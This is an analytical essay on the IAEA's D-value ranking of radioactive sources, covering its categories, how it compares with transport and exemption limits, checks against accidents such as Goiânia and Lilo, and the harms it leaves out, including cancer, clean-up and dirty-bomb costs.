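The IAEA sometimes used judgement to put sources in a less dangerous category than their ratios implied. A few cobalt-60 level gauges have ratios of up to 12, which would put them in Category 2, but the IAEA kept all fixed level gauges in Category 3 because most have lower ratios and people can seldom get at the stronger ones. Only one typical source moved down, an americium-beryllium source used for well logging, which also has a ratio of 12.

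The IAEA assigned no category to some uses. Caesium-137 sources for calibrating instruments range from 0.056 to 110 TBq, or 0.56 to 1,100 times the D-value. That range spans four of the five categories, so regulators have to decide case by case.

### Why five categories?

The IAEA weighed two dangers in choosing the number of categories. If it set too few, countries might later split them differently to suit their own needs, and the common international system would break down. If it set too many, the ranking would look more precise than it is, and regulators might find it too awkward to use.

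For the same reasons, the IAEA warns regulators against subdividing the five categories. But they may combine categories, which the 2003 report says could be useful in some cases.

The concern about precision is well founded. The IAEA gives D-values to only one significant figure, so a value of 0.1 TBq could stand for anything from 0.095 to 0.15. The 2003 report and the 2005 guide also differ tenfold on germanium-68, with the report listing a D-value of 0.7 TBq and the guide 0.07 TBq. The ranking lists germanium-68 mainly in small sources for checking PET scanners, which stay in Category 5 with either value. With ten or twenty categories, these sources would probably have moved to a different one.

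Wide categories also group together sources with very different ratios. Category 1 has no upper limit and includes sources that the IAEA moved into it, so its ratios run from 17 to 19,000,000. A regulator with many Category 1 sources and few inspectors would have to use the ratios to decide which to visit first.

### Does the ranking measure risk?

The IAEA's 2005 guide calls the system a "risk based ranking". A footnote defines risk broadly enough to include hazard, danger or the chance of harm. The label is correct by that definition, but it blurs the difference between hazard and risk.

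The A/D ratio measures only hazard, because the calculation of D assumes the source is already out of control. A typical cobalt-60 sterilisation plant has a ratio about 100,000 times that of a typical iridium-192 radiography source, but that does not mean it poses 100,000 times the risk. The plant has thick walls and interlocks, while a radiography source is small, portable and much easier to lose.

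The probabilities behind the D-value concern what happens after control of a source is lost. They include the 5% injury rate behind the later dose criteria and the likelihood the IAEA considered when it left out injuries to the foetus. The likelihood of losing control affects the ranking only when the IAEA or a regulator moves a source to a different category, as with the unsupervised RTGs and the accident-prone radiography sources. Even then, the IAEA used no accident rate and set no rule for how many accidents justify a higher category.

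Ranking sources by risk would require an estimate of how often each type goes missing. That depends on a country's inspectors, its record-keeping and the condition of its industry, so the same gauge could rank differently in two countries. The IAEA wanted a ranking that every state could use. It says that the D-values apply everywhere because they concern injuries, and that it ignored clean-up costs because these vary between states. The likelihood of loss also varies, so hazard is a sensible basis for an international list. However, a regulator who relies on the categories alone could spend too much on strong sources that are already well guarded and too little on weaker ones that often go missing.

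### Other limits for the same materials

The D-value is one of several activity limits that experts have calculated from an imagined exposure. Two others, the transport values A1 and A2, limit how much of a radionuclide may travel in a Type A package, a common kind of package that a severe accident could break open. A1 applies to material that cannot disperse, such as material sealed in a strong capsule, and A2 applies to other material. The IAEA considered basing its ranking on A1 and A2 but rejected them.

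*Update of the Q system to derive the A1/A2 basic values* (Louis, 2024) sets out the calculation for a working group that advises the IAEA. The calculation assumes an accident has destroyed the package and someone stands one metre away for 30 minutes. The person must not receive more than 50 millisieverts (mSv) to the whole body or 500 mSv to the skin. For gamma rays, 50 mSv to the whole body is about 0.05 Gy. A1 is the largest activity that keeps the dose from outside the body within these limits. A2 also accounts for material the person breathes in, swallows or gets on the skin.

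Exemption levels are far lower, because a source below them needs no regulation. They are based on a dose of 10 microsieverts a year to any one person, which is a five-thousandth of the whole-body dose used to set the transport values (Raffestin, Schneider and colleagues, 1998, *Practical Implications of the Adoption of Exemption Values in Transport*). A separate limit applies to the total dose to everyone exposed.

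| | D-value | A1 | A2 | Exemption level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or dose to avoid | severe deterministic injury | 50 mSv, or 500 mSv to skin | 50 mSv, or 500 mSv to skin | 10 microsieverts a year |
| Caesium-137 | 0.1 TBq | 2 TBq | 0.6 TBq | 10,000 Bq |
| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 TBq | 0.4 TBq | 0.4 TBq | 100,000 Bq |

The exemption levels in the table come from the 1996 international safety standards, and the transport values predate the regulations of December 2025. The working group had proposed lowering A2 for caesium-137 to 0.5 TBq and leaving the other three transport values unchanged. The new regulations allow ten years to switch to their revised values, according to WNTI, an industry body for nuclear transport.

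The transport values are higher than the D-values, even though they allow a much smaller dose, because they assume a much shorter exposure. The D-value allows for 1 Gy at one metre over 100 hours, while A1 allows about 0.05 Gy at the same distance in half an hour. The transport dose is a twentieth as large, but the exposure is 200 times shorter, so the permitted dose rate is ten times as high. From this comparison alone, A1 should be about ten times D, but it is 13 times D for cobalt-60 and 20 times D for caesium-137. Rounding accounts for some of the difference, and the two calculations also measure dose in different ways.

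A2 is lower than A1 for caesium-137 because loose caesium can do more harm on the skin or inside the body than from a metre away. For cobalt-60 the two values are equal because its penetrating gamma rays set the limit in either form.

The transport values, A1 and A2, are also capped at 40 TBq, which would have distorted the ranking. Louis explains that the rule-makers introduced the cap to guard against X-rays produced when matter slows beta particles, and kept it in the 1990s although they recognised that it was arbitrary. Tritium and nickel-63 therefore both have an A1 of 40 TBq, although their D-values are 2,000 TBq and 60 TBq. A ranking based on A1 would have treated equal activities of the two as equally dangerous.

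D-values are far higher than exemption levels. Raffestin and colleagues report that a household smoke detector may contain up to 33,300 Bq of americium-241, over three times the exemption level of 10,000 Bq. The D-value of americium-241 is 0.06 TBq, nearly two million times the amount in the detector. A pallet of 1,080 such detectors has a combined A/D ratio of only about 0.0006, well within Category 5.

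The limits do not all rank radionuclides in the same order. For the same activity, cobalt-60 is about three times as dangerous as caesium-137 by D-value and five times as dangerous by A1. But the exemption level for caesium-137 is a tenth of the level for cobalt-60, which makes it stricter. Rounding to powers of ten may exaggerate that gap, but exemption levels also concern a small dose over a year of ordinary handling, which is a different problem from a severe injury within hours or days.

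## How well do the D-values agree with real accidents?

Because nobody can test the D-values on people, the IAEA checked them in two other ways in 2006. It compared the values behind its 2003 ranking with values from the later risk approach, and it looked at whether sources that had injured people were above their D-values.

The agency did not expect the D-values to match real accidents closely. It estimated that uncertain data and assumptions could easily make the results vary by a factor of ten or more. A typical iridium-192 radiography source, for example, has an A/D ratio of 46. If the D-value for iridium-192 were ten times too low, the correct ratio would be 4.6, and the ratio alone would put the source in Category 3 instead of Category 2.

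### Two calculations of the same values

The IAEA compared the expert and risk results for the 65 or so radionuclides on its earlier lists. Given the uncertainties, it treated any difference of less than a factor of five as negligible.

Nearly all the results for D1, the dangerous activity for a source still in its capsule, were identical. This is unsurprising because the two approaches use the same dose criteria for sources outside the body and, for most radionuclides, the same dose per becquerel. They also share two scenarios: a bare source carried in a pocket for ten hours, and one lying a metre away from someone for 100 hours.

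Padilla and colleagues work through the calculation for caesium-137. In the pocket scenario, each becquerel gives the tissue 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ Gy per second. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, and the dose criterion is 25 Gy, so

dangerous activity = 25 / (36,000 × 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁵) = 1.18 × 10¹¹ Bq, or 0.118 TBq

A source carried in a pocket would need 0.118 TBq to count as dangerous, compared with 0.289 TBq for one a metre away. The lower figure sets the limit and rounds to the published D-value of 0.1 TBq. The Sandia team used the IAEA's inputs, so it confirmed the agency's arithmetic but did not test its assumptions.

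The comparison is more informative for D2, the dangerous activity for dispersed material, because there the two approaches use different criteria and different dose factors. A dose factor is the dose that an organ receives per becquerel. In the IAEA's own table, 21 expert values are less than half the risk value, although the IAEA reported only three. It also reported that none was less than a fifth, but the table lists carbon-14 at 50 TBq by the expert approach and 900 TBq by the risk approach, a ratio of 0.06, and nickel-63 at 60 and 500 TBq, a ratio of about 0.1.

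The gap for carbon-14 comes mainly from the dose factors. The experts used a lung dose per becquerel about 400 times the later figure, apparently because they assumed a chemical form that stays in the lung. For nickel-63, the change of criterion from 6 Gy in two days to 30 Gy-Eq in 30 days matters more.

The IAEA also gave the average ratio of expert to risk values for D2 as 1.1. This is correct but misleading, because high ratios raise an average more than low ones lower it. For example, one value five times too high and another five times too low have an average ratio of 2.6, not 1. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, which treats the two errors equally, the expert values are about 30% below the risk values.

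Most of these differences are on the cautious side, since a lower D2 makes a source count as dangerous at a lower activity. Many have no practical effect. Mercury-203's two D2 values differ fivefold, for example, but its D1 is lower than both and sets the D-value either way. The difference does change the D-value for about fifteen entries, including strontium-90 (1 TBq by the expert approach, 5 TBq by the risk approach) and americium-241 (0.06 and 0.2 TBq).

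These differences could have changed some rankings. With the later value for americium, the well-logging source that the IAEA moved down to Category 3 would have had a ratio of about 4 instead of 12, which would have put it in Category 3 without adjustment. A typical strontium-90 thermoelectric generator would have a ratio of about 150 instead of 740, even further below the Category 1 boundary.

The IAEA concluded that the two sets of values agreed well and that it did not need to revise the earlier ones. It used the risk approach only for radionuclides that had no value yet, so its list combines two methods. For example, the published D-values are 0.06 TBq for americium-241 and 0.2 TBq for americium-243, which makes americium-241 look about three times as dangerous, but the risk approach gives 0.2 TBq for both.

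Keeping the old numbers was still defensible. None of the old D-values is more than about twice the new one, which is a small error compared with a tenfold uncertainty. But carbon-14 and nickel-63 fail the IAEA's own factor-of-five test, and "good agreement" is too generous for the D2 results. The agency also reports that a separate check, using rules of thumb and dose factors from elsewhere, gave consistent results, but it gives no figures.

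### Sixteen accidents

For the second check, the IAEA collected published reports of lost or stolen sources and divided each source's activity by its D1. For cobalt-60, caesium-137 and iridium-192, D1 is also the D-value, so the result is the A/D ratio.

| Accident | Radionuclide | Activity (TBq) | A/D1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, Turkey | cobalt-60 | 23.5 | 783 | severe injury, life-threatening exposure |
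| Samut Prakarn, Thailand | cobalt-60 | 15 | 500 | 3 deaths |
| Goiânia, Brazil | caesium-137 | 50 | 500 | 4 deaths |
| Thermoelectric generators, Georgia | strontium-90 | 1,000 | 200 | 1 death, severe injury |
| Tammiku, Estonia | caesium-137 | 7.4 | 74 | 1 death |
| Yanango, Peru | iridium-192 | 1.37 | 17 | severe injury, life-threatening exposure |
| Radiography source (case 20) | iridium-192 | 1.2 | 14 | 8 deaths |
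| China | cobalt-60 | 0.37 | 12 | 2 deaths |
| Algeria (two entries) | iridium-192 | 0.97 and 1 | 11 | life-threatening exposure; severe injury |
| United States | iridium-192 | 1 | 11 | severe injury |
| Radiography source (case 43) | iridium-192 | 0.3 | 3.8 | severe injury |
| Radiography source (case 37) | iridium-192 | 0.26 | 3.3 | severe injury |
| Gilan, Iran | iridium-192 | 0.185 | 2.3 | severe injury |
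| Japan | iridium-192 | 0.19 | 2.3 | life-threatening exposure |
| Lilo, Georgia | caesium-137 | 0.12–0.16 | 1.2–1.6 | severe injury |

The ratio is only a rough guide to the outcome of any one accident. The Istanbul source had the highest ratio and killed nobody, while a radiography source with a ratio of 14 killed eight people. The radiography source may have been in a room with them for up to four months.

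### Goiânia

At the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, in central Brazil, moved to new premises. It left a caesium-137 teletherapy unit behind without telling the licensing authority, according to the IAEA's 1988 article *Radiation sources*. The building was later partly demolished, which left the unit unprotected. On 13 September 1987, two people who thought the unit might have scrap value removed the part that held the source, took it home and tried to take it apart. They damaged the capsule and sold the remains to a junkyard.

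The caesium was in a soluble salt that scattered easily and glowed blue in the dark. Over several days the junkyard owner's friends and relatives came to see it, and several families received fragments the size of rice grains. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin or ate with contaminated hands.

People soon developed stomach and bowel symptoms, which nobody connected with radiation at first. Then one patient suspected the capsule and took what was left of it to the city's public health department. On 28 September a physician recognised the signs of radiation exposure, and the next day a physicist measured high radiation levels, more than two weeks after the source had gone out of control.

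Twenty people went into hospital after the Goiania accident, and four of them died within four weeks of admission. The four who died had estimated whole-body doses ranging from 4.5 Gy to more than 6 Gy, and two other patients with similar doses survived. The IAEA's marrow model puts the dose that kills half of treated patients at 4.5 Gy. These outcomes are consistent with the model, but six patients are too few to test it properly. The IAEA's *The radiological accident in Goiania* (1988) also reports that 28 people had radiation burns.

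In Goiânia, a child swallowed about 1 GBq of caesium from a 51 TBq source, or about one fifty-thousandth of it. The IAEA counts the child's death as the only one from radioactive material taken into the body, and it used the case to set its ingestion scenario. That scenario assumes a person swallows one hundred-thousandth of the source, about half the fraction the child swallowed.

The rounding halves the intake that the scenario assumes. With the rounded fraction, Padilla and colleagues calculate that caesium-137 becomes dangerous through ingestion at 87 TBq. The Goiânia source contained less than that, so the ingestion scenario alone would not have classed it as dangerous, even though the scenario is based on that accident. The child's actual fraction would give a threshold of about 44 TBq, which the source exceeded. The rounding does not affect the D-value, because inhalation gives a lower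 D2 of 20 TBq and the pocket scenario gives a much lower D1.

The clean-up was enormous for a source that held less than 100 grams of caesium-137. Staff at a monitoring station in a stadium screened about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. A helicopter surveyed 67 square kilometres of the city, and cars with detectors covered over 2,000 kilometres of road. The surveyors found seven main areas of contamination. In some places the dose rate a metre away reached 1 sievert per hour, enough to deliver a potentially fatal dose in about three hours.

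The IAEA reports that 85 houses had significant contamination and that the authorities evacuated 200 people from 41 of them. Heavy rain spread the caesium further, and much of it settled on roofs. Workers demolished seven houses, cleaned 42 others and removed topsoil. More than 700 people took part in the response, which lasted until March 1988 and produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

The IAEA blamed the large volume of waste on very strict clean-up levels, which the authorities had chosen under political and public pressure. In the recovery phase, the authorities considered action wherever residents might receive 5 mSv in the first year, about a two-hundredth of the 1 Gy on which the D-value is based. According to *Goiania's Legacy*, an article from the International Radiation Protection Association, the waste is buried on the outskirts of the city and must stay isolated for 300 years,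 by which time about a thousandth of the caesium-137 will be left.

### Lilo

The accident at Lilo, near Tbilisi in Georgia, involved the weakest source in the table. Soviet troops had used the site for civil defence training, and the Georgian army took it over in 1992 without receiving a list of the radioactive sources there. The IAEA's *The radiological accident in Lilo* (2000) records that investigators later found 12 abandoned caesium-137 sources, one cobalt-60 source and 200 radium-226 sources. The sources had no clear labels or warning signs.

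Eleven servicemen developed skin injuries, most of them between April and August 1997. Gottlober, Bezold and colleagues (2000) found radiation ulcers in all eleven, and scans showed that ulcers reached the muscle. Several men needed repeated plastic surgery, and in four the ulcers came back after treatment in France and Germany.

The Lilo accident resembles the pocket scenario. *Lilo orphaned sources, 1996-1997*, Johnston's privately compiled database entry, records that a source was removed from one soldier's jacket. But the scenario assumes ten hours of contact, whereas the IAEA thought that most of the men had probably been exposed at intervals, or at a low rate, over 60 to 300 days. The accident therefore confirms that a source just above its D-value can cause a severe injury, but not that ten hours of contact is enough to cause one.

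### Where deaths begin

Every source in the table has a ratio above 1. The lowest ratio in a fatal accident is about 12, which fits the boundary at 10 between Categories 2 and 3. Six of the eleven accidents with ratios above 10 were fatal, and none of the five with lower ratios were. If the six fatal accidents were scattered at random among the sixteen, there would be about a 6% chance that all six had ratios above 10, so the pattern is suggestive but not strong.

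Nothing in the table supports the boundary at 1,000. The fatal sources all had activities between 12 and 500 times D1, which would put them in Category 2. The Goiânia source would be in Category 1 today only because the IAEA places all teletherapy units there. The Georgian generators reach a ratio of 1,000 if their activity is divided by the D-value for strontium-90, but that value assumes that someone has inhaled the strontium.

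The figures near the boundary are also uncertain. The IAEA wrote that the smallest source to kill a member of the public was the 1.2 TBq iridium source, but its table lists two deaths from 0.37 TBq of cobalt-60 in China. It also wrote that nobody died in one Algerian accident, but its 1988 list of fatal accidents includes a lost radiography source in Algeria, which is probably the same event. If so, deaths begin at about 11 times the D-value instead of 12, which makes little difference.

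The table omits a more important accident, which is in the 1988 list. A lost radiography source killed four members of a family in Mexico City in 1962, and the IAEA used their case for its model of slow exposure. Accounts of the accident usually put the source at about 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60, which gives a ratio of about 6, well below the boundary at 10. The family lived with the source for months, so their deaths are consistent with the idea that weaker sources take longer to kill, but they also show that a source with a Category 3 ratio can be fatal.

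The lowest ratio in a fatal case is lower still, at 1.6. In 1992, a brachytherapy source of 0.13 TBq of iridium-192 stayed inside a patient in Indiana, Pennsylvania, for four days, and she died. The IAEA mentions her death in the text but leaves it out of the table, without giving a reason. A source inside the body is much closer to vital organs than one in a pocket, and four days is nearly ten times the ten hours that the pocket scenario assumes. The case is therefore poor evidence against the boundary at 10 for a source lying in a room, but it shows how much the harm expected at a given ratio depends on the exposure scenario.

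A severe injury from a source below its D-value would be more serious evidence against the system. The IAEA describes a possible example in which a father deliberately placed caesium-137 in his son's bed and earphones over weeks or months. The boy needed surgery and suffered functional castration. The father had a licence for 0.14 TBq, which is 1.4 times the D-value, but the IAEA could not establish how much he used. The IAEA warns that amounts below the D-value can be dangerous when someone is exposed deliberately.

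### How much the accidents prove

The accident check is partly circular, because the D-value calculation starts from some of the same accidents and so should agree with them. The IAEA took the child's intake from Goiânia. It used Lilo, Yanango and Gilan to decide how large and deep an injury from a source in a pocket has to be to count, and how such a source moves about. It also considered the dose rates in fatal accidents, roughly 10 to 50 mGy per hour at a metre, when it set the criterion of 10 mGy per hour for a source in a room.

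Among the remaining accidents, Japan and the two weaker unnamed radiography sources give a fairer test because the IAEA does not cite them for its scenarios. Their ratios are between 2.3 and 3.8, which suggests that the D-values for common gamma emitters are not much too high. In the Japanese case, people kept the source in a room for six days and also handled it, and the IAEA classed the exposure as life threatening.

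The table is much weaker evidence on whether the D-values are too low, because it lists only events that harmed someone. If a hundred sources with ratios between 1 and 10 went missing and three of them injured people, the table would list only those three. A regulator therefore cannot use it to estimate how likely a lost source of a given size is to hurt anyone, or how long people can safely live near one.

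The table may also be missing injuries. In 1988, the IAEA acknowledged that some serious accidents might have gone unreported, and gave hand injuries to industrial radiographers as an example. Sources with low ratios would cause this sort of injury, so the lower end of the table is probably the least complete.

The accidents also involve only four radionuclides, and iridium-192 accounts for nine of the sixteen entries, so the evidence is best for the gamma emitters that people most often lose. None of the accidents tests the D-values for plutonium or americium. Those values depend on inhalation, and the expert and risk approaches often differ on them by a factor of three or more.

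Padilla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the D-value system is well suited to safety, especially when compared with real accidents, though they presented no new accident data. They were less sure that it is suited to security, because the physical and chemical properties of a material matter once it is dispersed.

Accidents since 2006 would make a better test, because the IAEA could not have used them to choose its assumptions. In 2010, for example, scrap workers in Mayapuri, a district of Delhi, took apart a cobalt-60 irradiator that a university had sold, and one of them died. A useful comparison would need the activity of each source at the time of the accident and how long people spent near it. It would also need to include lost sources that injured nobody.

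## What harm does the ranking leave out?

A source can do a lot of damage without severely injuring anyone, and the IAEA chose to leave most of that damage out of its ranking. Its 2005 guide excludes cancer, clean-up costs, social and economic disruption, and the deliberate swallowing of radioactive material. It also excludes injuries to the foetus, because the IAEA thought such cases would be very rare.

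The guide also leaves out the planned exposure of patients. It does rank the sources used to treat them, because such sources have been involved in accidents. In 2006, the IAEA treated chemical poisoning as a separate subject. It set no limit for depleted uranium, for instance, but warned that a large enough amount in the air could be an immediate danger to life or health.

### Cancer

The IAEA left cancer out of the ranking partly because it expected early injuries to overshadow any added cancers. It also argued that cancer risk rises with exposure, so a source in a higher category will generally carry a higher cancer risk.

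That argument works for the people closest to a source, because the same dose causes both kinds of harm, but it works less well for people further away. In *Radioactive Sources* (2021), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, pointed out that the ranking accounts for cancer only in the few people who would also be injured. It leaves out cancer in everyone whose dose is too low to injure them.

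Suppose 10,000 people each receive 50 mSv. The ICRP's usual estimate is that one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, so about 25 of them would die of cancer from the exposure. Each would have received about a twentieth of the 1 Gy on which the D-value is based, and none would have a radiation injury.

Nobody could find those 25 deaths in health statistics, because roughly 2,000 of the group would die of cancer anyway. The estimate of 25 is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that risk falls in proportion to dose. The ICRP advises against using such calculations to predict deaths from very small doses to large populations.

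A capsule lost in Western Australia can be used to compare cancer with injury for one person. In January 2023, an 8 mm caesium-137 capsule from a gauge fell off a truck somewhere on the 1,400 km journey from an iron ore mine to Perth. Its activity was 0.019 TBq, which gives an A/D ratio of 0.19 and puts it in Category 4. Searchers found it beside the road on 1 February, and the authorities knew of no injuries.

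At the dose rates used to calculate the D-value, someone carrying the capsule in a pocket would have needed about 62 hours to receive the 25 Gy that kills tissue, while the D-value scenario assumes ten hours. Someone who spent 100 hours a metre away would have received about 0.07 Gy, which is far too little to cause a severe injury but would raise the risk of a fatal cancer by about 0.3 percentage points, from a baseline of roughly 20% for most people. For a single lost source of this size, leaving out cancer makes little difference. The omission matters more when material spreads among thousands of people.

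### Clean-up costs and lost trade

The ranking leaves out clean-up costs because they vary from country to country. The IAEA also left out wider social and economic losses because there was "no methodology for quantifying and comparing these effects", especially between countries.

Both reasons are about measurement. The IAEA did not argue that the losses were small, and the clean-up at Goiânia had already shown that they could be large. The IAEA's public descriptions of the categories also mention contamination. If someone dispersed a Category 3 source, for example, the IAEA expects that the contaminated area would need cleaning up but would probably be no larger than a small fraction of a square kilometre.

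The Australian capsule never leaked, so nothing needed cleaning up, but the authorities still had to search 1,400 km of road for it. The cost of the search depended on where the capsule might be and very little on how much harm it could do. A capsule with ten times the activity would have been easier to detect, so finding it might have cost less.

A leak in Seattle was much more expensive. In May 2019, a contractor accidentally broke open a caesium-137 source in an irradiator at a University of Washington medical centre. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) that about 0.046 TBq escaped and spread through the building via the ventilation and lift shafts. The university closed the building until April 2021, and more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move. The total cost was an estimated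 $156 million.

The escaped material had an A/D ratio of about 0.46, which puts it in Category 4, and GAO presents the accident as an example of the damage that a Category 4 amount can do. The source as a whole belonged in a higher category. According to the National Academies, caesium chloride irradiators of this kind hold at least a Category 2 amount, so the source was already among those that call for strict control.

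The contamination around Cikande, an industrial district west of Jakarta, is a harder case for the IAEA. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that inspectors had detected caesium-137 in shipping containers of frozen shrimp from a company there. Indonesian investigators then found contamination at 22 production sites and linked it to a plant that had melted scrap metal. They tested more than 1,500 workers and residents and found caesium in nine of them. Public accounts from 2025 did not include the activity of the original source, so its A/D ratio is unknown.

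One shrimp sample contained about 68 Bq of caesium-137 per kilogram, below the 1,200 Bq at which the FDA intervenes to protect health. Someone who ate 10 kg of such shrimp in a year would receive about 9 microsieverts, less than the 10 microsieverts a year on which the exemption levels are based. American shops nevertheless recalled shrimp from the company, and the FDA blocked its products. From the end of October, the FDA also demanded certificates for shrimp and spices from Java and from Lampung in southern Sumatra. The United States is the largest buyer of Indonesian shrimp, so the restrictions affected many exporters who had nothing to do with the scrap plant.

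The damage to trade therefore had little to do with the dose to anyone who ate the shrimp. To estimate that damage in advance, the IAEA would have had to predict how foreign regulators, shops and customers would react, which is much harder than predicting how much radiation a capsule gives off. Cikande is good evidence that the ranking misses a serious harm, but it also lends some support to the IAEA's reason for leaving that harm out.

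### Deliberate poisoning

The IAEA's guide states, without explaining why, that the agency did not consider deliberate ingestion or food contaminated on purpose. The agency's 2006 warning about deliberate exposure to amounts below the D-value also covers swallowing.

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, died in London in November 2006 after swallowing polonium-210. A British public inquiry concluded that two men had deliberately poisoned him. The inquiry's estimate of how much he swallowed was below the D-value for polonium-210.

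The D-value assumes that only a tiny fraction of a source gets into any one person. That is reasonable for an accident but wrong for a poisoning, so his death does not show that the IAEA miscalculated. If the IAEA had allowed for poisoning, many D-values would have been so low that sources with almost no chance of injuring anyone by accident would have counted as dangerous, making the list less useful to regulators for preventing accidents, which are far more common. That is a good practical reason to exclude poisoning, but the IAEA could have stated it. The public description of Category 4, "unlikely to be dangerous to the person", is untrue if somebody intends harm.

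### The modelled cost of a dirty bomb

The largest estimates of economic harm are for a dirty bomb, which uses explosives to scatter radioactive material. For *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019), GAO brought together 18 experts and drew on two studies by Sandia National Laboratories, which had modelled an attack on New York with a Category 1 amount and a Category 3 amount of the same material.

| Modelled result | Category 1 amount | Category 3 amount |
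|---|---|---|
| Loss to the US economy | about $30 billion | about $24 billion |
| People evacuated | about 195,000 | about 102,000 |
| People relocated | about 14,000 | about 12,000 |
| Deaths caused by the evacuation | about 1,500 | about 800 |
| Early deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |

For any one radionuclide, a Category 1 amount is more than 100 times a Category 3 amount. But the modelled economic loss is only a quarter larger, and the evacuation deaths are slightly less than double. If these figures are roughly right, a ranking by economic loss would put the two sources close together and remove much of the distinction between the top three categories.

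The figures are fairly uncertain, though. Sandia had less time and money for the second study and scaled many of its results from the first. Both studies cover a single city, and neither gives a range of uncertainty. One of the experts thought the losses were too low. New York has good emergency plans and many modern buildings whose facades are easy to replace, and local people might insist on a more thorough clean-up than the federal standards Sandia assumed.

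The estimates of evacuation deaths are even rougher. Sandia based them on the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where evacuating people, many of them frail, led to many more deaths than radiation did. In both scenarios the deaths come to about 0.8% of the people evacuated, so the total depends almost entirely on how many people the authorities evacuate.

That number depends on policy. GAO cites federal guidance that recommends evacuation where people would otherwise receive 50 mSv in four days. If officials raised that level, fewer people would die in the evacuation and more would probably get cancer later. The dose that destroys bone marrow doesn't depend on policy, so it is a steadier basis for a threshold.

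### How the order changes

A ranking based on contamination would also put the radionuclides in a different order, because whether a radionuclide lasts for months or decades greatly affects how soon people can return to a contaminated house. That difference hardly matters in the D-value scenarios for an intact source, which last at most 100 hours.

Each of the three sources in the table has an activity equal to its D-value, so its A/D ratio is 1. The last column gives the number of decays in each source over 30 years, relative to the iridium source.

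| Radionuclide | D-value (TBq) | Half-life | Activity left after 10 years | Decays over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium-192 | 0.08 | 74 days | practically none | 1 |
| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 | 5.3 years | 27% | 10 |
| Caesium-137 | 0.1 | 30 years | 79% | 90 |

These three sources rank as equally dangerous, but over 30 years the caesium source undergoes about 90 times as many radioactive decays as the iridium source. The number of decays is only a crude measure of harm, partly because each cobalt-60 decay releases over four times as much gamma energy as a caesium-137 decay. Even so, the caesium source emits about twice as much gamma energy as the cobalt source over the 30 years.

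Accounting for how long sources stay radioactive can reverse the ranking of real devices. A typical iridium-192 radiography source of 3.7 TBq has an A/D ratio of 46 and is in Category 2. A typical caesium-137 level gauge of 0.19 TBq has a ratio of 1.9 and is in Category 3. But iridium-192 decays much faster, so after about ten and a half months the gauge has the higher activity, and over 30 years it produces nearly four times as many decays as the iridium source.

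Chemical and physical form can matter as much as lifetime, but a becquerel of caesium-137 has the same A/D ratio whether it is in a solid ceramic or a soluble powder. The National Academies describe the caesium in gauges as a ceramic or glass that does not readily dissolve or disperse. Cobalt and iridium sources are solid metal. The caesium chloride in many irradiators is a powder that dissolves in water. In 2008 an earlier National Academies committee named it as the radioactive material of most concern and warned that people might have to demolish contaminated buildings and stay out of the area for years.

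A regulator can adjust a source's category to account for the contamination it could cause. But irradiators containing caesium chloride are already in Category 1, the highest, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between Category 1 sources by how much contamination they could cause.

### Proposals for a wider basis

In 2008, the National Academies committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses most civilian sources or delegates the job to states, consider how much land a source could contaminate when deciding whether it needed extra security. The committee also recommended that the government phase out the stronger caesium chloride sources.

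The National Academies' 2021 committee went further, recommending that the IAEA, the NRC and other organisations consider rebuilding their categories to account for cancer and for economic and social effects, and then revise their security rules to match. It reasoned that a system based only on deterministic injuries might not protect society well enough. The committee offered no formula for the new ranking, and it declined to judge which radionuclides were riskiest because it had not examined how easily they disperse or how well their owners guard them.

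The earlier proposal is easier to put into practice. A regulator could keep the A/D ratio for safety and add a separate measure of contamination for security, without deciding how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death. Contaminated area is also easier to compare between countries than monetary damage. A federal task force on source security came close to such a measure in 2010, when it defined a significant dirty bomb as one that contaminates a square kilometre enough to give people 20 mSv in the first year. According to GAO, every agency on the task force, including the NRC, endorsed the definition, but the NRC does not use it in its regulations.

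GAO's experts generally agreed that economic losses and evacuation deaths were better measures of a dirty bomb's harm than early deaths from radiation. One expert added that, by the NRC's test, even Category 1 and 2 material would hardly justify special security, because a dirty bomb made with it would be unlikely to kill anyone through radiation. This is a good argument about dirty bombs, but it doesn't cover intact sources, which can kill when someone finds or steals them.

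Other parts of the US government already consider economic damage when deciding what material to protect. GAO reported in 2024 that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which helps owners protect or replace their sources, and an office of the Department of Homeland Security both do this. As a result, they run programmes to secure material that the NRC's stricter security rules do not cover.

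### The replies

In 2004, NRC staff proposed judging threats by early deaths from radiation, but added that land contamination might need to be considered too. In 2005, the commissioners approved the use of early deaths and told the staff not to develop standards for contamination on their own. After Fukushima, the commissioners again declined to treat economic consequences as equivalent to the protection of public health and safety.

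The NRC's position had not changed by 2025, when it responded to GAO in *Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability Office Recommendations*. It wrote that its security policy was still based on health effects and that existing rules were adequate. It quoted the federal task force, which had found no significant gaps beyond those agencies were already addressing. The NRC called the task force's members independent experts, but the NRC itself chairs the task force. In 2010, the task force had also recommended that the government take economic consequences into account.

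NRC staff have also argued that rules which prevent a release of radiation prevent the economic damage as well. This is true of the sources that the rules cover, but it does not help to decide which sources they should cover. A health-based threshold could miss a source that is unlikely to injure anyone but expensive to clean up after.

The NRC's criticism of the modelling is more persuasive. In its *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit*, NRC staff objected that GAO had made faulty assumptions about the risk and consequences of an attack, and had ignored federal efforts to prevent one and limit the damage. The Sandia studies do start from an attack that has succeeded. The D-value somewhat similarly assumes that someone has already lost control of the source, but Sandia's results depend much more on what the authorities do next.

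A regulator at GAO's meeting made the related point that economic effects are hard to quantify, and that any model used to set rules has to be reproducible. The IAEA's critics have answered part of its original objection, because there are now estimates of economic effects for particular American scenarios. But a regulator in Indonesia or Brazil could not use those estimates to rank a source. Countries differ in property values, clean-up standards and how much they depend on exports, so they could not easily share a ranking by cost.

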